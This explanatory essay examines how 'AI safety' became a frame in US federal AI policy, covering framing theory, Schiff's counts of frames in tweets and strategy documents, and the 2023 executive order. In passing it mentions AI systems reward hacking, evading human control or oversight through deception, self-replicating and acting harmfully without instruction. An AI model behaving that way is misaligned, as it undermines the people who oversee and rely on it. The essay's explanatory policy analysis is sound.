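# AI safety as a frame in US policy

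## What is a policy frame, and what does the AI safety frame say?

In United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI), "AI safety" is one way of defining what is at stake. On this view, the main problem is that advanced AI systems may cause severe harm through misuse, malfunction, or loss of human control. Federal policymakers took up this view in 2023. Before then, they had mostly discussed AI as a source of economic growth, a threat to rights and fairness, or a contest with China. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff noted that an "AI safety" frame had risen in popularity, citing the new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, and several international AI Safety Summits. The Trump administration has since renamed the institute twice, and its name no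 longer includes the word "safety". Whether policymakers have also dropped the frame depends on what a frame is.

### How framing works

The term "frame" comes from the study of political communication. Robert Entman's much-cited *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs. Journalists who used it treated civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' "atheistic aggression" and recommended US support for the other side.

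Entman also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. The psychologists then described the same two programmes by the number of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

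A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American political elites debated whether to fight at once or try sanctions first. They tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat that option as news, and it won few supporters.

A policy frame is a way of presenting a many-sided issue that selects what the problem is, who or what causes it, and what government should do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) points out that the definition of a problem also shapes which actors and institutions have a say in solving it. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) recounts the well-known case of civilian nuclear power. While Americans associated reactors with economic progress and technical expertise, a closed group of specialists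 made the policy. Opponents then linked reactors to danger and environmental damage, and the specialists began to lose their monopoly.

AI was easier to move between policy fields than nuclear power because it had no settled place in government. Jacobson and colleagues studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and found that advocates could attach AI to whichever existing field, such as insurance or criminal justice, suited them best. They call this "subsystem shopping". How the problem is defined affects whose expertise seems relevant. If the problem is bias in hiring software, the obvious experts are civil-rights lawyers and social scientists, and people the software turned down can also contribute. Biologists and security officials are the obvious experts if the problem is that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, and much of their work will be secret.

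### Four frames for AI

The safety frame is a fourth alongside the three that Schiff compared using data from 2017 to 2019: innovation, ethics and competition. In the innovation frame, AI is chiefly a source of growth and productivity, and advocates want more research funding and a larger trained workforce. In the ethics frame, the main problem is AI's effect on rights, fairness, privacy, accountability and trust, and Schiff expects proponents to favour stricter regulation and precaution. In the competition frame, the main problem is that the United States may lose an AI contest, above all to China.

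People who use different policy frames will ask different questions about a new AI model that finds software flaws faster than human programmers can. Someone focused on innovation will ask how soon firms can adopt it, and someone focused on competition will ask whether China has one as good. An ethicist may want to know whose work was used to train it and who is responsible for its mistakes. In the safety frame, the urgent question is whether a criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's computers, or whether the model might do so without being told to.

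| Frame | Main problem | Who stands to be harmed | Favoured remedy | Natural home in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The country may miss the growth and productivity that AI offers | Firms, workers and consumers who would have gained | Research funding, training, light regulation | National Science Foundation; Department of Commerce |
| Ethics | AI may damage rights, fairness, privacy, accountability and trust | People subject to automated decisions, especially groups that already face discrimination | Stricter rules, transparency, means of redress | Regulators of consumer protection, finance and health |
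| Competition | The United States may lose an AI contest, above all to China | The nation, in its economy and its defence | Faster development at home, military investment, limits on rivals' access to technology | Department of Defense; national-security staff |
| Safety | Advanced AI may cause severe harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control | The public at large and, in the extreme case, humanity | Testing before release, safeguards, monitoring | The AI institute at NIST, with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security |

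The last column shows tendencies, and an agency can fit more than one row. The National Science Foundation, on its page *Super Intelligence*, justifies its research spending by citing "U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness", which combines the innovation and competition frames. The government's main office for AI safety developed inside NIST, an agency whose stated mission belongs to the innovation frame. The U.S. Department of Commerce's page on the *National Institute of Standards and Technology* gives the laboratory's purpose as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness.

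The remedy a speaker proposes often reveals their frame sooner than their description of the problem does. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes Christina Montgomery of IBM, who asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". That approach suits the innovation frame. It can also suit the ethics frame, since a biased hiring tool and a faulty medical one need different rules. It fits the safety frame badly because, if one general-purpose model can both write advertisements and help with a cyberattack, the danger lies in what the model can do, and officials have to examine it before anyone decides how to use it.

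The competition frame encourages speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects AI companies' responses to the White House's request that year for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

### What the safety frame contains

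Schiff describes the safety frame briefly, in a footnote and in an appendix paragraph on how he chose his frames. He writes that it contains elements of the ethics frame and adds considerations of existential risk. He links these considerations to a "Threat to Humanity" frame that Department of Homeland Security analysts had listed in 2017, so the idea was present in government well before the institute existed. He did not measure the safety frame, and his remarks are an informed observer's comments on a trend that began after his data ended.

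Schiff's method shows how recent the distinction between safety and ethics is. He identified each of three frames with a list of words, and had no separate frame for safety. The ethics list includes words beginning with "safe", the phrase "human control", and words for misuse and harm, while "weapon" is on the competition list. A message from 2018 warning that people might lose human control of AI, or turn it into a weapon, would have counted as ethics, competition or both.

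Existential risk, the element that Schiff singles out, is the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that also covers very large-scale harm from which humanity could recover, such as an engineered epidemic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety as a research field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both argued that an AI far more capable than people could end in catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their worry into five technical problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. By contrast, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes AI ethics as a field that formed around principles such as fairness, transparency,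 privacy and accountability, and that puts the experience of affected communities at its centre.

Researchers disagree about whether existential risk should define AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that associating the two has overshadowed decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems, and that it troubles people who work on safe AI but don't share the concern about existential risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms. If policymakers define safety broadly, it covers much of what ethics advocates care about, so they and safety advocates could want the same laws. A narrow definition lets a government claim to have dealt with AI safety after addressing only a few extreme dangers.

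Official usage spans this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks (which include effects on the labour market). The American institute has worked from a shorter list since June 2025. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its mandate covers capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This narrower version of the safety frame may be called the security framing.

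Technical writing usually distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) cites a definition of safety as the prevention of "unintentional harm to life or critical systems", but notes that international reports often use the term more broadly to cover all risks from advanced AI. The safety frame in American policy also covers both accidents and attacks.

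### Models, tests and legal instruments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model leaves this category as newer ones overtake it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A rule for frontier models therefore needs a definition of which models count, and that definition has to stay up to date.

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, describes how the federal government does this. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was the institute's name at the time.) A company agrees to give government evaluators access to a model before the public can use it, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that the evaluators can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.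 Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The results support "voluntary product improvements" by the company. NIST writes standards and measures things, but it is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release.

A legal duty would have to come from elsewhere, such as a statute or an executive order. A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only as far as the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it without Congress.

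As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for developers of frontier models and directed NIST to write guidelines on safety and security. On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an order that told agencies to revise or rescind the policies stemming from Biden's order. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, stayed in effect because it predated Biden's order and did not depend on it.

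### Signs that a frame has taken hold

Talk alone is weak evidence that a frame has standing in government. Entman cautions that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. In the case of AI ethics, *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, finds that advocates were remarkably successful in drawing attention to social and ethical questions but only partly successful in policy, where ethics was added on top of a traditional innovation strategy.

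Schiff's evidence for the safety frame was an office and a set of international meetings. Framing theory and the history of other policies suggest four more signs. The six signs are a rule of thumb, and a frame may show some without the others.

1. Official vocabulary: laws, orders and agencies use the frame's own terms. Entman takes from the sociologist William Gamson the point that a phrase such as "affirmative action" can carry a whole frame, so that anyone who avoids the phrase risks losing credibility.
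2. An office: somebody in government has the problem as a job. Baumgartner and colleagues observe that institutions which reformers create in a burst of attention remain after the attention fades.
3. Money and staff. When crime became a national issue in the late 1960s, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, as Baumgartner and colleagues report. An office without a comparable commitment may be little more than a sign on a door.
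4. Binding duties: the law obliges companies to do something about the problem, and a company that fails to do it faces a penalty.
5. An international forum, in which governments meet to discuss the problem under that description.
6. Survival of a change of government. This is a severe test for any policy that rests on executive orders, because a new president who dislikes the frame needs no vote in Congress to undo them.

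Some of these signs are easier to produce than others. A president can change the vocabulary, set up a small office or send a delegation to a summit without new legislation, but lasting budgets need Congress, and broad duties on private companies usually need a statute.

Vocabulary is also the easiest sign to misread, in either direction. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled "Super intelligence", and the former AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Yet on 24 November 2026 that office published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a request for comment on draft guidance. "SI" is the new official abbreviation for super intelligence, and "uplift" is the field's word for the extra ability an AI system gives someone attempting a task, including a harmful one. Guidance on measuring uplift is the kind of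 work the safety frame calls for.

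## How was AI framed in US policy before 2023?

Before 2023, innovation was the strongest frame in federal AI policy, though the ethics and competition frames were catching up in Congress. Some policymakers worried about dangerous failures and misuse, but researchers who counted frames in those years put these concerns in other categories. Schiff's study of political messages, with data from January 2017 to December 2019, shows both the older frames and how hard it is to find safety among them.

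### Congress, the public and the press

Schiff compared three groups. For the public, he collected 4,895,518 Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI. For policymakers, he found accounts for 639 of the 645 people who sat in Congress during those years and searched their messages for AI terms such as "machine learning", "algorithm" and "facial recognition". Of the about 1.1 million messages these members had posted, only 1,477 concerned AI, and more than half of the members had written none of those. For the press, he took 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence".

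He then sorted the messages by keyword. Words such as "invest" and "productivity" marked the innovation frame, "rivals" and "arms race" marked competition, and "bias" and "privacy" marked ethics. One keyword was enough to place a message in a frame, so a message could count towards several frames.

| Group | AI messages or articles | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4,895,518 | 925,642 (19%) | 242,804 (5%) | 189,640 (4%) |
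| Congress | 1,477 | 417 (28%) | 413 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* | 5,773 | 5,170 (90%) | 3,921 (68%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The percentages for the *Times* are high partly because newspaper articles are much longer than tweets, and so more likely to contain a keyword by chance. The innovation list includes common words such as "business", "change" and "faster".

Over the whole period, congressional messages about AI used the vocabulary of innovation and the vocabulary of ethics almost equally often. But hardly any used the vocabulary of ethics at the beginning of 2017, while about half did by the end of 2019, when it was more common than the vocabulary of innovation. The share using the vocabulary of competition rose from about 0 to about 25 per cent. Among the public, the share using the vocabulary of ethics grew only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent, so members of Congress were not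 simply repeating what people said on Twitter.

These percentages are based on 1,477 messages over three years, fewer than ten a week for all of Congress, and only 42 members posted about AI ten times or more. Schiff smoothed the figures with two-month averages, but a few members who posted often could still have shifted them substantially.

### Did Congress follow the public?

Schiff also wanted to know whether public messages led to congressional ones. Comparing the raw totals would mislead, because any two things that both grew between 2017 and 2019 would seem to be connected. He therefore used a time-series method called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which can remove a trend by looking at changes from one week to the next. For the public's effect on Congress, his model amounts to this:

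Δyₜ = βΔxₜ + eₜ + θeₜ₋₁

Δyₜ is the change in the number of congressional messages since the week before, and Δxₜ is the change in public messages. β is the strength of the link between them. eₜ is the part of this week's change that the model doesn't account for, and θ is the effect of last week's unexplained part on this week's change, as when a lull follows a burst of messages.

The table gives his estimates of what happened in Congress in a week when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how far the weekly numbers usually are from their average. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were none. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

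| Messages counted | Extra congressional messages that week | Rise over the usual number | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The percentages are approximate. The 22.4 per cent figure is based on Congress usually posting 6.66 AI messages a week, but 1,477 messages over three years is about 9.4 a week. At that rate, the same rise would be nearer 16 per cent.

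Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but had no special influence on ethics. The estimate for ethics is too imprecise to show that members ignored the public on that subject, since it is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as the one for innovation. Schiff acknowledges that the public may have had some influence on ethics.

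The direction of influence is also uncertain, because the model compares messages from the same week and can't show who moved first. When Schiff reversed the model and used Congress to predict the public, he got a similar p-value (0.002) but a rise of only 2.4 per cent. He takes the smaller rise as a sign that influence ran mainly from the public to Congress. However, the congressional numbers are small and volatile, so any movement the two groups share will look larger as a percentage of them than as a percentage of the public's 31,000-plus messages a week.

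His second method, vector autoregression, gives better evidence of who influenced whom. It predicts each group's messages from those that all three groups posted in earlier weeks. The public's earlier messages accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's, while Congress's accounted for almost none of the variation in the public's. Yet when he added a delay of one to three weeks to the simpler model, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. He acknowledges that a news event that prompted both groups to post could also produce much of the pattern. People who use the hashtag #AI also don't represent the public well, since Twitter users tend to be younger and more educated than Americans in general, and are more often male.

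### Correcting for the sorter's mistakes

A keyword search can flag messages that don't use a frame and miss others that do. To measure how often this happened, Schiff read 1,000 randomly chosen messages from Congress and 1,000 from the public, and compared his own judgement with the search results. For the ethics frame in Congress, 98% of the messages the search flagged did use the frame (a precision of 0.98), and the search caught 87% of all the messages that used it (a recall of 0.87).

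With these two numbers, anyone can estimate the true total. Of the 413 messages flagged as ethics, 98 per cent, or about 405, were correct. Those 405 are 87 per cent of all the ethics messages, so the full number is 405 divided by 0.87:

413 × 0.98 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 465

The same sum for the other frames gives the following results.

| Group and frame | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
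| Congress, innovation | 417 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 417 |
| Congress, ethics | 413 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 465 |
| Congress, competition | 187 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 232 |
| Public, innovation | 925,642 | 0.98 | 0.95 | about 955,000 |
| Public, ethics | 242,804 | 0.96 | 0.70 | about 333,000 |
| Public, competition | 189,640 | 0.86 | 0.91 | about 179,000 |

In the uncorrected figures for Congress, innovation leads ethics by four messages, but after the correction ethics leads by almost fifty. The public's measured interest in ethics also rises, because the search missed three in ten of the relevant messages, but it is still about 7 per cent of the total, compared with nearly 20 per cent for innovation. The correction assumes that the search made mistakes at the same rate throughout the three years and that Schiff's own reading is correct.

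### Safety as an ethics keyword

This kind of correction cannot separate safety from ethics, because every word beginning with "safe" counted as ethics. Schiff's AI vocabulary also includes "self-driving" and "AV START", the name of a Senate bill on self-driving cars. A senator's message that self-driving cars would make the roads safer would therefore have counted as AI ethics, though it could just as well be praise for innovation. The published totals are not broken down by keyword, so there is no way to tell how many of the 413 messages were about safety in any sense.

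Running the same search on congressional messages from 2026 would not solve the problem, because a count of "safe" would include mentions of child safety, as when a member wants to keep chatbots from harming teenagers, and public safety, as when a member praises or attacks police use of facial recognition. These members need not have any view about catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. The search would also miss a warning that AI could help terrorists design a virus, unless it contained a word beginning with "safe". Because the government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, even messages about official testing of dangerous capabilities may not include the word.

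A separate dictionary for the safety frame would need longer phrases, such as "loss of control", "catastrophic risk", "frontier model" and "AI safety institute". It would also need rules to exclude road safety, police work and most talk of child safety. Some cases would remain hard, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself, which is both a malfunction and a problem for parents. The dictionary would have to be updated as new names and terms appeared, or a change in official vocabulary would look like a change in people's concerns.

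A researcher could test such a list of safety phrases with the rule Schiff used for his own keywords. He kept a keyword only if at least 75 per cent of its uses in a random sample had the intended meaning. The researcher could then read a sample of messages to see how many messages about safety the list had missed. That sample would have to cover several years, because a phrase that worked well in 2023 might be useless by 2026.

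### Federal strategy documents

Official documents give a fuller view of government thinking than tweets, which are short and political. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed on its AI website as key strategy papers. They included technical reports, budget papers and statements of ethical principles, and most came from the executive branch. He coded about 2,300 pages by hand, labelling each relevant paragraph with the problems, solutions and frames he found in it.

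| Frame | Documents in which it appears | Documents in which it is the most frequent frame |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Competition (which he calls "geopolitics") | 37 | 4 |

In the remaining seven documents, no single frame led. Agencies mentioned ethics in almost as many documents as innovation, but they gave innovation far more attention. They also tended to value ethics as a means to something else. In 2020, for example, the Department of Commerce treated bias as an obstacle to adoption, worrying that suspicions of it "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology".

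Safety is one of sixteen policy problems in Schiff's study. He divided them into "traditional" problems (the economy, technology and defence), "transformative" problems (society and ethics) and "hybrid" problems. He classed safety as hybrid, along with privacy and trust, because agencies rarely discussed it in terms of harm to people and often justified it by economic or strategic goals.

Schiff put other parts of what is now the safety frame in different categories. He classed misuse by hostile actors and unreliable performance as traditional problems, and value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, as a transformative one. Federal agencies had therefore written about much of what safety advocates now discuss, but Schiff had no reason to treat these passages as one subject. Adding up his categories now would include a lot of ordinary engineering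 and military work.

The more extreme fears about AI were rare. Schiff dropped artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, from his list of problems because the 63 documents mentioned it fewer than 63 times. Schiff also found that agencies rarely cited warnings from famous figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as reasons to act, although these had attracted much attention in the press. Agencies cited technical advances, such as AI victories at chess and Go, far more often than scandals, accidents or protests.

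Many agencies did, however, propose to assess the risks of AI systems, set standards for them and monitor their use. Schiff draws on the multiple streams framework, a theory of policymaking in which people develop solutions partly independently of problems. In this theory, an issue reaches the government's agenda when someone joins a problem to a solution at a politically favourable moment. If the theory is right, safety advocates could draw on existing proposals for testing and standards, which were usually meant to encourage people to adopt AI.

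Schiff did all the coding for the study himself, and another reader might have divided the problems differently. The government also chose which documents to put on the website, so the documents show the strategy that officials wanted to present. They leave out lobbying, private meetings and most of the work of Congress.

### Killer robots and threats to humanity

Researchers who used other lists of frames came closer to counting fears about dangerous AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began with the competition frame alone, looking for uses of it in the media and asking what each speaker wanted to achieve with it. According to CSET's *Mainframes*, the Americans who most often used the frame to spur action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. They had an interest in larger AI budgets or lighter rules, though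 that doesn't make their warnings about China false.

For a later study, CSET analysts searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames, which they called AI Competition, Killer Robots, Economic Gold Rush and World Without Work. CSET reports that AI Competition was the most common. Killer Robots is the closest to the safety frame, but a story about autonomous weapons need not involve any loss of control, since the weapons may kill only the people their owners intend to kill.

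CSET's *Contending Frames* also reports that more than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the four frames. Many were plain financial reporting about AI companies. In Schiff's study of the *New York Times*, by contrast, 90 per cent of articles counted as using the innovation frame. The results differ partly because the studies covered different publications. They also required different amounts of evidence for a frame, which heavily affects how common it appears to be. Schiff required only one keyword, and an article about a company's quarterly profits is likely to include the word "business" or "growth".

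Government analysts also had a typology of frames. Schiff refers to a 2017 paper on AI and critical infrastructure, from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis, that sets out seven frames, some about benefits and some about threats. One is "Fueling the Surveillance Machine", which would fit within the ethics frame. Another is "Threat to Humanity". Although it made the list, strategy documents from the same period suggest that few officials talked about AI in that way.

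### Counts since 2023

Schiff's data end more than three years before safety became prominent in federal policy, so they can't show how much the use of that frame grew relative to the others. Later studies cover many more bills and policies, but the three described here do not measure the safety frame separately.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ha that used software to find topics and positive or negative language in short summaries of 204 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2021 and 2024. Pham and colleagues, at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, examined 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025. They found that civil rights, safety and security were prominent themes, but they focused mainly on how legislators copy wording from one bill to another.

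Carvão and colleagues come closest to measuring frames. They score policy documents on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has several weighted parts. In the safety and security score, testing and evaluation counts for 25 per cent. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight count for 15 per cent each, and whistleblower protection, outside audits, and physical or individual safety count for 10 per cent each.

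To produce a score, the researchers cut a document into overlapping 200-word passages. A language model converts each passage, and the definition of each part, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then compares the lists and keeps the passage most similar to each definition. Unlike a keyword search, this can connect a rule about "adversarial evaluation" with the definition of testing even if they share no words.

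The instrument does not clearly separate safety from national security. Carvão and colleagues chose 20 documents as models of safety and security policy, and these scored an average of 53.3 out of 100 for safety and security and 54.7 for national security. The researchers included cybersecurity in both attributes and argue that the overlap is real, since an attack on an AI system can endanger both its users and the country. This fairly describes many policies, but testing whether officials had moved from a broad concern with safety to a narrower security framing would require a measure that separates the two.

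The same difficulty arose in a larger test, in which Carvão and colleagues applied the instrument to 883 American public-sector documents from AGORA, a Georgetown database, and compared its results with those of two commercial language models. All three gave broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. They disagreed mainly about which documents belonged under safety and which under national security.

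Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores also do not distinguish between promoting something, restricting it and exempting people from it. A bill to abolish safety testing could therefore score as highly on testing as a bill to require it.

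## Why did safety become a federal concern in 2023?

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report what their tests had shown about dangers such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves. For years, federal agencies had proposed testing AI systems, but mostly to encourage people to adopt them.

One explanation is that the public suddenly became alarmed when specialists already had proposals and politicians wanted to act. Another is that AI companies and a wealthy foundation promoted the alarm and funded people who brought it into government. The first explains the timing better, though the second may explain some of the policy content. The evidence for the second mostly shows access to government rather than influence over policy.

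### Kingdon's three streams

The first explanation follows the multiple streams framework, the model that Schiff applied to federal strategy documents. The political scientist John Kingdon published it in 1984, after studying American health and transport policy. Kingdon wanted to know why an idea's time comes when it does. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, explain that he adapted it from a theory of how organisations make decisions. It has three streams:

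- Problems. Policymakers can attend to only a tiny fraction of the problems around them. A "focusing event", such as a disaster, can suddenly draw their attention to one.
- Proposals. Specialists develop solutions slowly, and others criticise and modify them. A proposal has a better chance if it is technically feasible and fits policymakers' values.
- Politics. Policymakers need a motive and an opportunity to act, which depend on the national mood, interest groups and who is in office.

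Major change happens when the three streams meet during a brief "window of opportunity". Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and money in promoting a solution, try to bring the streams together. They often have the solution first and wait for a suitable problem. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because they can use an opportunity but can't create one.

The model is easy to apply loosely, because almost any new policy can be described in hindsight as three streams meeting. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later chapters on the framework, but only 334 that applied it. A fair test has to allow the model to fail. It would count against the model if policy had changed in 2023 with one of the streams missing, or if the proposals that failed had been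 just as feasible as those that succeeded.

### A problem without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. The launch was unusual for a focusing event because it involved a popular product rather than an accident. People could see that AI had improved, but somebody still had to persuade them that the improvement was dangerous.

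On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation, as well as concerns about propaganda and jobs.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a much shorter statement on 30 May. Its only sentence, quoted by Carvão and colleagues, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and executives signed it. Because the statement proposed no remedy, both people who wanted a pause and people building the next model could sign.

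*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung 2025) finds that the new models also provoked widespread concern about existential threats in the United Kingdom, and that the British government changed its approach to AI in response. It held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, two days after Biden signed his order. The British response makes it less likely that staff in Washington alone made safety a federal concern. Companies and campaigners may still have influenced both governments, since many of them worked in both countries.

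The problem stream therefore contained many concerns about AI by the summer of 2023, but more of them were predicted harms than actual ones. No catastrophe had occurred that would have challenged officials who doubted the predictions.

### Three proposals

Specialists proposed three main tools for dealing with dangerous models. Licensing would require companies to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. Model evaluations would test for dangerous capabilities. A compute threshold would apply rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

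Schiff finished his study of federal strategy documents just as ChatGPT appeared. He suggested that ethical proposals often stalled because they were not technically feasible or conflicted with policymakers' values, and predicted that advocates who turned their concerns into concrete solutions "may find a willing audience". Safety advocates were in a good position to do this because an agency can ask for a test result or compare a number with a threshold more easily than it can reduce inequality. However, a test that is easy to write into a regulation may still be a poor measure of danger.

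The three tools required different legal authority. A general licence for AI models would need a statute and probably a new agency, while officials could write guidance on evaluations without a statute. A threshold only determines who falls under a rule, so it could be used in either a statute or guidance.

### Politicians look for something to do

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He asked for independent audits, safety standards that included tests for dangerous capabilities, and a new agency to license the most capable models. Companies seldom ask the government to license their own main product, and Altman's request made it harder to dismiss regulation as hostile to business. It also raised the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

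On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to study bias and privacy. The promises were not legally binding, but the administration now had a list of practices that leading companies had publicly accepted.

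The subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September. It proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It also included legal liability for harm, export controls and protections for children.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, began a series of closed-door forums on 13 September. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), an October newsletter, recounted critics' complaint that senators were seeking advice largely from executives who stood to profit from AI. The critics also doubted the executives' professed support for regulation.

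By October 2023, both parties had shown interest, but Congress had not passed a licensing law. The president's executive order included evaluations and a compute threshold, which he could impose without a vote in Congress, but not licensing. This fits Kingdon's model well, since the policies that succeeded were the ones the political opening allowed.

The speed fits Kingdon's account less well, because he expected proposals to become acceptable gradually. Cairney and Jones contrast his account with Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, in which attention shifts suddenly to an issue and can produce rapid change. Licensing went from Altman's testimony to a bipartisan framework in under four months, which looks more like a sudden shift. Testing, rather than licensing, became policy, and it had a longer history in federal documents.

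### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to demand information from AI companies. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) cites the Act as a means to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

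The definition of such a model combines size with dangerous ability. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and it can do many kinds of task. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
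- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The first two concern misuse, and the third is loss of control, which strategy documents before 2021 had rarely discussed. Adding safeguards that stopped customers from using the dangerous abilities did not exempt a developer from the definition.

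Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft or attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave to find its flaws. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, but companies' first reports were due about six months before that deadline. Until the guidance was issued, Biden required companies to report the results of any tests a company "has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested its model for self-replication therefore had no result to report on that subject. These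 provisions were far weaker than a licensing requirement, because they required companies to inform the government but did not let officials stop a release over a test result.

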